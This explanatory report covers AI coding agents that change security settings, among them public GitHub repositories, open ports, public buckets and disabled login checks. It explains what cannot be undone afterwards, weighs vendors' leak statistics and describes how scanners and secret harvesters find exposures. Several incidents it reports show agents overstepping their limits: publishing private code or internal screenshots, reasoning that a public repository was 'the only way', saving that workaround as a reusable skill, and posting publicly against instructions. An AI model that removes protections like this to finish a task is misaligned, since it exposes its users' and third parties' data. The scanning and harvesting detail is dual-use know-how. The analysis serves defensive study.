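# Security settings opened by AI agents: what cannot be undone once they are closed

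## What can be closed again and what cannot

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and changing systems. Software firms use them to write and repair programs, and to manage the rented computers and storage (the cloud) on which those programs run. This work regularly involves security settings, which determine who may read a file, connect to a machine or use a service. When a setting blocks the task, the agent can often change it with one command and change it back with another. Restoring the setting keeps new visitors out, but it does not return what earlier visitors took or undo what they did.

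In an invented example, a small firm that makes software for clinics keeps its code on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The code is in a private repository, a project folder that is closed to outsiders and keeps every earlier version of every file. The firm's build, the automatic process that assembles a program from its code, keeps failing because the build machine doesn't have permission to read the repository. A developer asks an AI agent to get the build working.

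At 14:00 the agent runs `gh repo edit --visibility public --accept-visibility-change-consequences`. Anyone who can visit the site can now read the code and fork it (copy it into their own account). GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* lists further consequences: the logs of past builds become readable, GitHub switches off the repository's push rulesets (limits on what people may upload), and it publishes the change as activity that the public can see.

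At 14:01 the build succeeds. At 14:04 a harvester clones the repository, downloading the whole project with its history. A harvester is an automated program that collects exposed secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system) and tests whether they work. The current files contain no secrets, but a version from the spring contains the password to the firm's patient database, which accepts logins from the internet. At 14:06 the harvester logs in, copies the patient records and creates a second account for later visits. At 14:17 the developer sees the change in the agent's closing summary. At 14:20 she runs the same command with `private` in place of `public`.

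The exposure window, the time from when a setting lets outsiders in until somebody closes it, lasted twenty minutes. Nobody thought of the old password until the next morning, when a colleague revoked it at 9:04. The validity window, the time during which a copied secret still works, therefore lasted nineteen hours, and hiding the leak did not shorten it. Revoking the password did not disable the harvester's second account, which still works.

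Making the repository private again does not undo everything, even on GitHub's own servers. Forks made during those twenty minutes stay public, detached from the original. GitHub does not say that push rulesets are restored automatically, so the developer has to check them herself. GitHub can undo more than its customers can. When a fault briefly made some imported repositories public, it set them to private, deleted any public forks and notified the affected users. But neither GitHub nor the owner can delete a clone on someone else's computer.

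Agents have made similar openings in practice. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes a manufacturer where a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there that showed a utility company's billing records. As in the earlier example, the obstacle was an automatic reader without a login. GitHub's image proxy fetches pictures anonymously, so pictures from a private repository appear broken to reviewers, according to an agent's log in TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports a smaller incident in which an earlier version of that model posted an internal file as a public gist, GitHub's format for sharing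 snippets, against the user's intent.

The long flag in the 14:00 command is a partial safeguard. A request on GitHub for such a flag pointed out that people saw a prompt before a visibility change, but commands run with nobody at the keyboard did not trigger one. GitHub's *gh-repo-edit* manual page now lists the flag as required. The flag probably stops some careless scripts, but an agent can type it as easily as the rest of the command, so its presence is not evidence that a person agreed to the change.

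### Four changes and the way back from each

**An opened port** can be closed again. A port is a numbered entrance through which a computer accepts network connections; port 22, for instance, usually serves remote logins. On AWS, Amazon's cloud, a security group sets which addresses can reach which ports, and a rule with the source `0.0.0.0/0` admits every IPv4 address. The command `aws ec2 revoke-security-group-ingress` removes an inbound rule, after which new connections fail.

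Closing a port may not end connections that already exist. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, a connection under a rule that admits everyone is normally untracked if the outbound rules are equally open, and it drops as soon as the rule is removed. If the rule admitted a narrower range of addresses, AWS tracks the connection and lets it continue until it times out. The default timeout is 432,000 seconds (five days) on most machine types and 350 seconds on one newer generation. It counts only idle time, so an intruder who occasionally sends data can stay connected longer. Someone may therefore stay connected after an agent closes a port it had opened to a large block of addresses, but might have been cut off if the agent had opened it to everyone. A network ACL, a separate filter around the machine's part of the network, cuts both tracked and untracked connections.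 On Huawei Cloud, by contrast, inbound rule changes apply to existing connections immediately, according to *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*.

Inbound rules cannot stop a program that an intruder left running on the machine. If the outbound rules allow it, the program can open a connection from the inside, and the security group lets the replies in.

**A public bucket.** A bucket is a named container for files at a cloud storage provider, and it can be private or open to anyone. New buckets on Amazon's storage service S3 are private, as AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains, but users can attach a policy or an access list that allows public access. A separate setting, Block Public Access, overrides both. An agent trying to make a file load in a browser may therefore have to remove the block and attach a public policy. `DeletePublicAccessBlock`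 removes the block on a single bucket, and `PutPublicAccessBlock` restores it. AWS's *Configuring block public access settings for your S3 buckets* explains that S3 applies the strictest combination of the bucket, account and organisation settings, so a block on the whole account can make the agent's change harmless.

AWS's *PublicAccessBlockConfiguration* describes the four settings that make up the public access block. `BlockPublicAcls` and `BlockPublicPolicy` reject new public access lists and policies but leave existing ones in force, so turning on only these two does not end public access that has already been granted. `IgnorePublicAcls` and `RestrictPublicBuckets` stop existing lists and policies from granting public access. They do not delete the old policy, which would admit the public again if anyone later lifted the block, so a clean reversal also removes the policy. None of these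 settings affects files that visitors have already downloaded.

An AI agent can switch off authentication, the check that a person or program is who it claims to be. Google's Cloud Run, a service that runs a customer's program behind a web address, checks every caller by default. According to Google Cloud's *Allowing public (unauthenticated) access*, the flag `--no-invoker-iam-check` turns this check off and `--invoker-iam-check` turns it back on. The same page also describes leaving the check on but granting `allUsers`, which means everybody, the right to call the program. If the agent did this, the program stays open until someone removes the grant, even with the check on. Closing access affects only future requests. It cannot take back answers the program has already sent to strangers, and any orders, deletions or new users they entered through it remain in its database.

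Closing a port or a storage bucket stops further access through it, but deleting a published password from a file does not make the password inaccessible, because the repository keeps the older version. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that Hush Security, a firm that works on machine credentials, checked up to seven earlier revisions of 7,681 configuration files. It found 243 files in which a secret was gone from the current version but still present in an older one. AI agents can also find secrets in old revisions. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security firm GitGuardian planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and set an AI agent to work on it. In every run in which it investigated, the agent found eight of them, including a key that the developer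 had removed in the very next commit (saved version).

An owner can go further and rewrite the repository's history with a tool such as `git-filter-repo`, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says the data can survive in clones, forks, cached pages and pull requests (proposals to merge a change). The site's administrators can purge the cached pages and pull requests, but not other people's clones. Rewriting can even make the data easier to find, because anyone with an old clone can compare the two histories to see exactly what the owner removed. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns that deleting the whole repository does not help either.

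GitHub advises owners to start by revoking the exposed secret or rotating it, which means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. It adds that rewriting the repository's history may then be unnecessary. Waiting for the secret to expire is unreliable, because 80% of the credentials in Hush's sample that had a defined expiry policy did not expire by default.

### Three effects that outlast the setting

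Nobody can undo the copying of a password or a diagnosis. But a password is useful only while some system accepts it, and the owner controls that system, so the owner can make a copied password worthless without access to the copy. Among copied data, this is possible only for secrets such as passwords.

Most other copied data cannot be replaced in this way. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reported that the security company Apiiro found the owner password of a medical-records database in a public file. That password is easy to replace, but if somebody has already used it to read the records, replacing it does not make them private again, and the patients cannot change their medical histories. Some data become less sensitive with time, whether or not anyone closes the repository. A screenshot of an unreleased feature, for example, matters little after the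 release.

Exposed secrets that still work can be fully repaired if the owner replaces all of them, which can mean replacing more than the secret that first leaked. In an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's AI agent found one leaked secret on public GitHub, signed in with it and began pulling data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys and passwords. Help Net Security reports that the agent obtained the first data five minutes after starting its search. Revoking the leaked secret would have blocked new sign-ins with it, but any other secrets taken from the vault would have kept working until someone revoked each one.

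An intruder can also add accounts, create keys, and alter files. These changes remain after the owner closes the setting and revokes the original secret, as the second database account in the example did. In principle, the owner can repair each one by deleting the account, revoking the key, or restoring the file from a backup older than the intrusion. But the owner does not know how many changes the intruder made. Finding one strange account does not rule out others, so the owner has to investigate before making repairs.

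The severity of an opening thus depends less on which setting the agent changed than on what data that setting protected. A public bucket of patient files is about the worst case, because the files can't be replaced the way leaked keys can. If a repository holds only code and keys, and the keys are revoked before anyone uses them, the lasting damage can be limited to the loss of the code's confidentiality.

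### Six points in time

Six moments describe an exposure, and the example has all of them.

| Point | In the example | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 14:00 | The owner's audit log |
| Found | 14:04 | Mainly with the outsider |
| Used | 14:06 | The log, if any, of the system that accepted the secret |
| Noticed by the owner | 14:17 | With the owner |
| Closed | 14:20 | The owner's audit log |
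| Secret revoked | 9:04 the next day | With the owner, if anyone knew what to revoke |

The two most important delays are time to discovery and time to first use. Time to discovery runs from the exposure until an outsider first finds it, which took four minutes here. Time to first use runs from the exposure until someone first tries to use what it revealed, which took six minutes here. The five minutes in the Microsoft case measure neither delay, because they are counted from the attacker's search, and the secret may have been public for much longer.

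If the owner closes an open port before anyone finds it, nothing more needs to be done. Closing a public repository protects a secret in it only if nobody has found the secret yet. An outsider may copy a password while the repository is public and try it a month after the owner has closed the repository. Once someone has found a secret, only revoking it helps.

An owner can usually tell when a setting was opened and closed, because both are changes to the owner's own system. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule, *GitHub Private Repository Turned Public*, that searches GitHub's audit log every five minutes for the change in the example. It would have raised an alert by about 14:05, a minute after the clone. Elastic rates such alerts as low severity, however, so somebody might still not have read it until 14:17. The owner also knows when they noticed the change.

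It is hard for an owner to see when someone finds exposed data, because a clone sits on a computer the owner cannot inspect, and a download from a bucket leaves a usable record only if the owner arranged for one beforehand. Use is also hard to see, because a login with a valid secret looks like a login by its rightful holder. Researchers who want to date the discovery and the use have to prepare the exposure themselves. They set up a honeypot, a decoy system or bucket that records who visits it and what they do, or they leak a planted key, a working but harmless secret whose every use they log.

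An exposed secret often has no revocation date because its owner has not revoked it. When the owner does, this should be the easiest step to date, since the owner performs it. The owner must first know that the secret was exposed, which in a repository means checking old versions and build logs as well as current files. Scanning programs help find keys in a recognisable format, but Cybernews reported Apiiro's finding that two common scanners mostly missed a password typed into an ordinary command. In Hush's sample, 55% of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identified the vendor.

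Sometimes the owner does not even know when the opening happened. An agent can create a public repository without anyone deciding that it should be public. Until June 2026, GitHub's own tool for agents made a new repository public whenever the agent left out the privacy setting, as *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) explained in proposing the opposite default. The manufacturer's billing screenshots were in an employee's personal account, which its security team did not monitor. They were still online when the researchers contacted the company, and until then the security team had no date for any of the six points.

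## How often AI agents make such changes, and why

The firms that published counts in 2026 could not measure how often AI agents open things to outsiders, because they didn't know how many tasks agents carried out or in how many of those the agents changed who has access. They searched public places, mostly GitHub, for material that didn't belong there, and then looked for signs that an agent was involved. The leaks are real, but it is much harder to tell how much of each one an agent caused.

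These firms also sell protection against the problems they count. That probably influences which figure gets the headline, but it isn't a reason to discard their figures.

### Secrets in commits that carry Claude's name

The largest count is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), which covers 1.94 billion public GitHub commits made during 2025. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, puts the leak rate at 3.2% for commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

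Whoever saves a commit can add a line that names a co-author. GitGuardian counted a commit as co-authored by Claude Code if that line contained Anthropic's address. The 3.2% therefore covers commits that a person made with Claude's help, and excludes those that an agent made under its own GitHub identity, which GitGuardian counted separately. The line doesn't show whether Claude wrote a secret, such as a password, into the code or the developer pasted it in. If a developer deletes the line, the commit looks like purely human work.

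The two percentages are probably the number of secrets per hundred commits, not the share of commits that contain one. GitGuardian describes the 1.5% as the share of commits that contain a credential, but dividing its total of 28.65 million new secrets by the 1.94 billion commits also gives 1.5%. Since one commit can contain several secrets, the share of leaking commits should be lower. The 3.2% looks like the same kind of ratio, because Claude Code's commits made up 0.4% of everything scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

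The yearly average also fits badly with the monthly figures in the same report, which peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits in August and fall to 13 in December. A yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, and this one should be well below it because roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December. GitGuardian doesn't explain the mismatch.

The monthly series is the more useful of the two because it compares Claude Code with human-only commits and shows how the gap changed. The gap was widest in August, when Claude Code's rate was about 2.4 times the human one, and had effectively closed by December. GitGuardian links the fall to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. The new model may have helped, but GitGuardian also describes a steady decline after July and August, so the fall seems to have begun before the release. The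 users also changed. Claude Code co-authored 22 public commits in January and 2.16 million in December, so hardly any of December's users can have been there at the start.

Commit size could account for much of the August gap. From April on, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as the baseline. If secrets were spread evenly over lines of code, that would double the number of secrets and leave only a factor of 1.2 to explain. By the end of the year, commit sizes and leak rates had both evened out, as one would expect if size was the main cause. However, another passage of the report describes Claude Code's commits as remaining "consistently larger", which makes this explanation less certain.

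GitGuardian doesn't control for the kind of project. A web application that calls a payment service, a database and a language model needs at least three keys, while a library of sorting functions needs none. According to GitGuardian, developers who come to programming through AI tools favour ready-made services such as Supabase, a hosted database. Leaked Supabase secrets rose by 992% in 2025, and leaked keys for AI services by 81%, to 1,275,105.

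Users' experience is a similar problem. The number of developers active on public GitHub grew by a third in 2025, to nearly 22.8 million. If newcomers rely more on agents and would also leak more keys when working alone, Claude Code's rate would be high even if it caused none of the leaks. Separating these effects would require comparing the same developers before and after they started using an agent, or giving the same tasks to people with and without one.

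One of GitGuardian's exclusions could push the figure the other way. GitGuardian removes repositories with extreme leak rates, including those whose pattern suggests automated generation or repetitive committing. This keeps a few unusual projects from distorting the average, but it might also remove some projects in which an agent committed code unattended.

On this evidence, by the end of 2025 a commit with Claude's label was about as likely to leak a secret as a human one. Agents could still account for a growing share of all leaks, because they do a growing share of the work. According to GitHub figures cited in Xataka's *Pulsar “Sí, y no vuelvas a preguntar” en Claude Code parecía inofensivo*, AI agents accounted for more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March.

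In a summary of its report, GitGuardian warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers decide what to accept and push. This is a fair point about developers who read the commit, but a weaker one when the secret is in a file the developer has never opened.

### Commands saved with the password in them

Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it writes the approved command, character for character, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder.

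Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, describes a typical case. A developer asks Claude for a quick look at a database, and Claude proposes a command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=` and the password, because the database requires it. When the developer permanently approves the command, Claude Code saves it, including the password in plain text, in its file of approved commands.

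The file should stay on the developer's machine. Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the program that records a project's versions, ignores. But GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this list is the developer's own, not the project's, so it isn't copied with the repository. Cybernews reports that the security company Apiiro identified three gaps in this protection: a clone on another machine, a folder that becomes a repository only later, and a file that somebody has already committed. In each case, a routine commit can upload the password along with the code.

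A password can be published this way without anyone deciding to publish it. The agent needs the password for a command, the developer wants fewer interruptions, and the commit includes whatever is in the folder. The leak starts at the permission prompt, which is meant to keep the agent in check.

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found 104,185 copies of the file in 103,617 repositories. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of these copies (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret, and that together they held 1,379 distinct ones. Apiiro's headline total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes older versions of the file, a shared settings file that teams commit on purpose, and saved transcripts of conversations with agents.

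More than a third of the 1,379 secrets gave direct access to a database. There were also 23 AWS keys and 43 remote logins for public servers, some for the root account, which has full control of the machine. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also identified 63 organisations.

The 1.1% figure understates the risk for people who have used the agent for a long time, because approved commands accumulate in its files. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes.

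Apiiro also looked at who had committed the files. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, about half, Claude was listed as co-author of a commit that changed the file. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the agent's part, but it is a loose measure. The label shows that Claude helped with the commit, although the developer may only have asked it to commit everything. A missing label doesn't rule the agent out either.

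Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that the program excludes the file from Git when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that GitGuardian disagrees. The company examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This is good evidence that the program wrote the lines. It doesn't show who committed the file, but the three gaps in the ignore list are enough to explain how a file made by the program could be exposed.

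Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and concluded that it comes from the program around the model, not the model itself. Cornelißen writes that Claude Code was the only one of the 16 coding agents Apiiro examined that stored the full command in such a file by default. The figures therefore describe a feature of Claude Code and should not be applied to AI agents in general.

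Two other firms have counted secrets in the same file. Lakera, a security firm owned by Check Point, investigated after a developer noticed copies of the file in packages on npm, a public registry where programmers download ready-made code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports Lakera's results. GitGuardian's count covers everything that reached public GitHub over almost two years, including files their owners later removed.

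| Count | What the firm searched | What it found | Did the secrets work? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro | Copies on public GitHub, 1–3 November 2026 | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of 104,185 files | Not tested; one owner confirmed a live key | iTnews |
| Lakera | About 46,500 npm packages, by April 2026 | Credentials in 33 files; 428 packages contained the settings file | Described as live | TechTalks |
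| GitGuardian | Uploads to public GitHub, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 secrets in 23,276 projects | 5,343 worked when detected | Infobae |

GitGuardian's total is more than twenty times Apiiro's figure for current files. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed, because a search of what is public today can't find a file deleted last month. GitGuardian's count is the better measure of how often such leaks happen. GitGuardian also tested the keys, which Apiiro did not, and about one in six worked.

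Both firms may be missing some, because scanners often overlook a password typed into a command. iTnews reports that when Apiiro ran two popular scanners over its 1,122 files, gitleaks flagged 564, TruffleHog flagged 643, and both missed 215.

The monthly number of these leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and had fallen to 959 by October. GitGuardian says it doesn't know what changed. The commit figures for 2025 also rose steeply and then fell within a few months. Any rate for a product that changes this quickly goes out of date in about half a year, so the 3.2% is not a reliable figure for agents in late 2026.

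A key in an agent's file is weak evidence that the agent leaked it, because people also put many secrets in these files themselves. *The New .env*, from the security vendor Radware, looked at instruction files, which coding agents read at the start of every session. It attributes more than eight in ten of the exposed keys to a person who typed in a working key to get the tool running and then forgot it. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and notes that popular setup guides tell users to put their keys there.

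### The screenshots

The agents had a more active part in the leak that the security firm Glow reported in September 2026. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports over 13,000 internal images in more than 900 public repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations (343, according to TechRadar). The billing screenshots from the manufacturer described earlier are among these images. Images from a financial services firm showed its internal treasury and settlement console and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showed a walkthrough of the console for moving money.

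Each case that Glow investigated began with an ordinary request from a developer, who asked an agent to prove that a visual change to a program had worked. The reviewers needed pictures from before and after the change. People can attach pictures to a pull request in the browser, but agents work from a command line, and GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach pictures at the time.

According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), the agents next tried uploading the pictures to a private repository in the developer's personal account. Either the upload failed, or it worked but the reviewers couldn't see the pictures. The agents then created a public repository and uploaded the pictures there.

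Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with Claude Code and Opus 5. The test project was a version of Minesweeper in a private repository, and the developer asked the agent to change the colour of the header and show the result. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent names two requirements: the reviewers must see the images, and the repository must contain only `index.html`. It calls hosting the images elsewhere "the only way" to meet both, and says it therefore created a new public repository named `pr-assets`.

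The agent could instead have put the pictures in a second private repository, given the reviewers access and sent them links, or it could have told the developer that it was stuck. The first option would have taken more steps and wouldn't have displayed the pictures inside the pull request, and the second would have left the task unfinished. The agent knew that the original repository was private and the new one was public, so ignorance of the settings doesn't explain the choice. But in the quoted passage, privacy comes up only as the reason the pictures wouldn't load.

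Glow's reproduction is evidence of how an agent can come to make something public without an attacker's involvement or a request from the developer. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Glow describes a single run and doesn't say how many times it tried. Glow also calls the agent's reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but doesn't say how many agent logs it saw from them.

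At one software vendor, agents serving several engineers began publishing screenshots as a workaround in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill (stored instructions for a recurring task) to use on every development ticket. The agents uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

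An agent with such a skill can publish the pictures without running into the obstacle again. A thousand images can therefore result from one solution that other agents copied, so the total of 13,000 is a poor measure of how many separate times an agent chose to make something public. The number of organisations is a better guide to how widespread the behaviour is.

Some of the images may not have resulted from an agent's choice. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source program that puts review screenshots online. Glow reports that in several large firms, the agent had found the program and used it to get around the missing function. Elsewhere, a developer may have installed it without checking where the images went.

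The proportions can't be calculated because, as Mynavi News points out, Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. It also hasn't said whether any outsider downloaded them. Its count may well be too low, since 93% of the cases involved a repository under an employee's own username, where an employer wouldn't normally look, and Glow expects more organisations are affected.

### Ports, buckets and login checks

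All these counts concern passwords and pictures, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents open ports, make buckets public or switch off login checks. Anyone can see a commit on public GitHub, and it may name the agent. But when an agent changes a firewall rule from the command line, the change is recorded in the customer's own cloud account, under the developer's name if the agent uses the developer's login. An outside firm can scan the internet for open ports but can't tell from the scan who opened them.

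Infrastructure code would be easier to study. Many firms describe their servers, ports and storage buckets in text files, and a program builds the system from them. A researcher could collect such files from public repositories, select the commits labelled as an agent's work, and count the rules that allow connections from any address. The researcher would still have to judge whether each rule is appropriate, because anyone should be able to connect to a public web server but not to a patient database. A file on GitHub also doesn't prove that anyone built the system it describes. To learn what agents do when a restriction blocks their task, it would be better to give them such a task in a working cloud account and record what they change.

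In a count of finished applications, the Israeli security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). These tools let people without engineering training make and publish software by describing what they want. About 5,000 of the assets, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data.

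Many of the others may be public on purpose, so the 5,000 is the relevant figure. It probably combines several kinds of failure. Some applications may never have had a login. In others, the maker may have left a privacy setting unchanged, and Red Access's researchers did mention the settings of some of these tools. In still others, the AI may have removed a login check to get something working. Only the last kind involves an AI removing an existing protection, and the total doesn't show how common it was.

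The Red Access figure of 5,000 applications also lacks a comparison with software written without AI tools, which can be missing login checks too. During 2025 GitGuardian found thousands of privately run code servers and software registries that were open to the web without proper authentication, and it did not attribute them to agents. Without a comparison, the Red Access figure doesn't show whether AI tools make missing logins more common per application. The tools may make them more common overall simply because more people can now publish an application.

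### Why agents open things

In most of the cases, the agent opens access because a restriction blocks the task, it has the rights to remove or bypass that restriction, and doing so is the quickest way to get a working result. In the clinic example, the build machine couldn't access a private repository, and in Glow's cases, pictures wouldn't load because the repository was private. The saved passwords fit this pattern less well, because the agent supplies the password that the database requires and doesn't open anything itself. A developer who chooses "don't ask again" is doing something similar, since the prompt holds up the work and a permanent approval is the quickest way past it.

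An agent can also easily check whether a build passes or a picture appears, but no error message appears if strangers can see the picture too. An agent that keeps trying until the errors stop will therefore sometimes leave a setting too open, even if nothing in the model favours openness. Training might strengthen this tendency. A model that developers reward for finishing tasks could plausibly learn to treat denied access as another error to fix, though none of these cases tests that idea.

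AI developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models. Examples include the public gist described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's July 2026 report that a model built for long-running tasks had posted to public GitHub against its instructions. These individual incidents don't show how often the behaviour occurs. The reports carry some weight as evidence that it does occur, because a developer can usually see more of what its model did than an outside firm can, and neither company gains customers by reporting it.

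The OpenAI incident is more worrying because a clear rule wasn't enough to stop the model. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, there is no mention of a rule against publishing, so a clear rule might have been enough in that case.

Agents don't always open a setting to get past an obstacle. GitHub's tool for agents used to make new repositories public by default, so there was no restriction to get past. The settings file is also a partial exception, because the damage comes from how the program stores an approval. Changing the software can stop such leaks, even if the agents behave as before.

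If obstacles are the main cause of the screenshot leaks, the leaks should become rarer once agents have a proper way to attach a picture. GitHub provided one on 1 September 2026. Mynavi News reports that version 2.99.0 of GitHub's command-line tool has an `--attach` option for pull requests, issues and comments, which coding agents can also use. Comparing monthly counts of new public screenshot repositories before and after that date would be a fair test, but Glow doesn't break down its published totals by month.

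Even if the explanation is right, the leaks wouldn't stop at once. The option requires permission to write to the repository, and it doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition firms run on their own machines. Developers also have to install the new version. The agents at the software vendor had saved a skill that sends them to a public repository, and they may keep following that skill until somebody rewrites it.

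## How exposed things are found: the channels and a simple model

Whether an opening does harm depends largely on who finds it before somebody closes it. Outsiders usually find open ports and public repositories by running programs that search for them around the clock. Some programs try every address, while others wait for an announcement or guess at names, and these methods differ greatly in speed.

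### Trying every address

A computer that accepts connections from the internet needs an address. In IPv4, the older address format, an address is a number of 32 binary digits. That allows 2^32 addresses, or about 4.3 billion, which is few enough to try them all.

A scanner sends each address a SYN packet, a short message that asks to start a connection on a particular port. An open port answers, a closed port refuses, and most addresses stay silent. Since one small packet per address is enough, the scanner's speed depends mainly on its own internet line. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Years of ZMap*, put the limit of a gigabit line at 1.488 million packets a second. At about 1.5 million, a full sweep takes:

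4,294,967,296 addresses ÷ 1,500,000 per second ≈ 2,863 seconds ≈ 48 minutes

Measured times are close to this. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) introduces the free scanner of that name and reports a sweep of one port in about 44 minutes from an entry-level server on a university building's network. The scanner skips reserved address ranges, which saves a few minutes. *Zippier ZMap* (Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) reports a sweep in 4.5 minutes on a line ten times as fast.

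ZMap scans addresses in a scrambled order to avoid flooding one network after another. It starts at a random number, repeatedly multiplies by a fixed number, and each time keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime slightly larger than 2^32. With a suitable multiplier, this reaches every address exactly once. For example, with small numbers, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 7 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. The scanner only needs to store its starting number, its current number and the multiplier.

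The owner of a newly opened port therefore can't predict when a given scanner will arrive. If one machine sweeps continuously for that port, leaving it open for five minutes gives it about a 10% chance (5 in 48) of being probed. With ten such machines sweeping independently, the chance rises to 67%, because the port avoids a probe only if all ten miss it. Ten is an invented number, and the true number of machines varies from port to port.

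Many of the scanners belong to companies. Durumeric and colleagues attribute 35% of the packets in internet-wide TCP scans in early 2024 to the scanning tool ZMap, and most ZMap traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers. Criminals also use ZMap, and variants of two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) have included it. The first scan of an open port may well come from a firm that sells reports on exposed systems, but the owner can't assume so.

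A 48-minute sweep covers only one port. With 65,536 port numbers, a single machine would need about six years to try them all on every address. Scanners therefore concentrate on the ports most likely to lead to something useful. If an agent opens port 22 for remote logins, that port is likely to be probed sooner than port 48213 would be. An unusual port is still weak protection. Durumeric and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of plain HTTP web services run on the standard HTTP port, and such findings have prompted work on scanners that choose ports more cleverly.

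An answer to the scanner's first packet shows only that something at the address accepts connections. The scanner has to connect again and exchange a few messages to learn whether it is a database without a password. This second step is quick because only a small share of addresses answer.

Sweeps don't work for IPv6, the newer format with 128-bit addresses. A standard IPv6 subnet, the block of addresses for one local network, has 2^64 of them, and a scanner sending 1.5 million packets a second would need about 390,000 years to try them all. To find a machine on IPv6, an outsider needs a list of addresses already in use or a name that leads to one. Many machines also have an IPv4 address, where a sweep finds them.

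### GitHub's feed and its search

GitHub publishes a feed of events in public repositories, so a harvester doesn't need to try addresses to find repositories there. The feed includes uploads of code, new repositories and, as in the clinic example, private repositories that become public. Anyone can read it. A harvester fetches the latest events, clones the repositories involved and searches the files for secrets.

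GitHub controls the speed of this channel. *Public events API delayed by five minutes* (GitHub, 2018) announced that events would reach the public feed at least five minutes late. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events* gives a delay of 30 seconds to six hours, depending on the time of day. GitHub (2025) announced, as part of changes for October 2025, that events had taken up to eight hours to appear and would now be available almost immediately. These statements are hard to reconcile, and an owner can't use them to work out how many minutes of exposure are safe.

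The 2018 notice gives no reason for the delay. *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (ramimac.me, 2024) says the delay gives GitHub's own secret detection a head start on attackers. Its author also leaked an AWS key on GitLab, a similar site, and nobody abused it within a week. The author suspects that attackers prefer GitHub because more people publish code there and because GitLab offers no comparable feed. One key is weak evidence for either explanation, but it suggests that the choice of site can matter as much as the length of the exposure.

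*Who's watching private repos turn public?* (Codatus, 2026) has the best measurement for a repository that changes from private to public. In this experiment with 75 planted keys, the first use came after six minutes. That would fit a five-minute delay plus a minute to clone the repository and test the key, but the experiment doesn't show which channel the visitors used.

Harvesters can also use GitHub's search. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019), in *How Bad Can It Git?*, uploaded a known piece of text once a minute for a day and timed how long it took to appear in the search results. The median was 20 seconds, with a range of half a second to over four minutes. They also found that a single account searching every 30 minutes could stay within GitHub's search limits and still see about 99% of the new files that matched their queries. These measurements date from 2017 and 2018, and GitHub may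 have changed its search since. They also cover only files uploaded to a repository that was already public, and GitHub might take longer to index a whole repository that has just become public.

Even so, six minutes is not a guaranteed minimum. *CloudKeys in the Air*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes thieves who used a key within five minutes of its exposure on GitHub in 2023, although the researchers had deleted it from the current files right after uploading it. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports a shorter delay in its title. The harvester in the clinic example, which arrived after four minutes, was therefore quick but not implausible.

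### Guessed names, certificate logs and device indexes

An Amazon storage bucket's web address contains its name, but Amazon publishes no list of bucket names. Someone looking for open buckets has to guess an exact name and request the address. The reply shows whether the bucket doesn't exist, is closed, or is open to the public.

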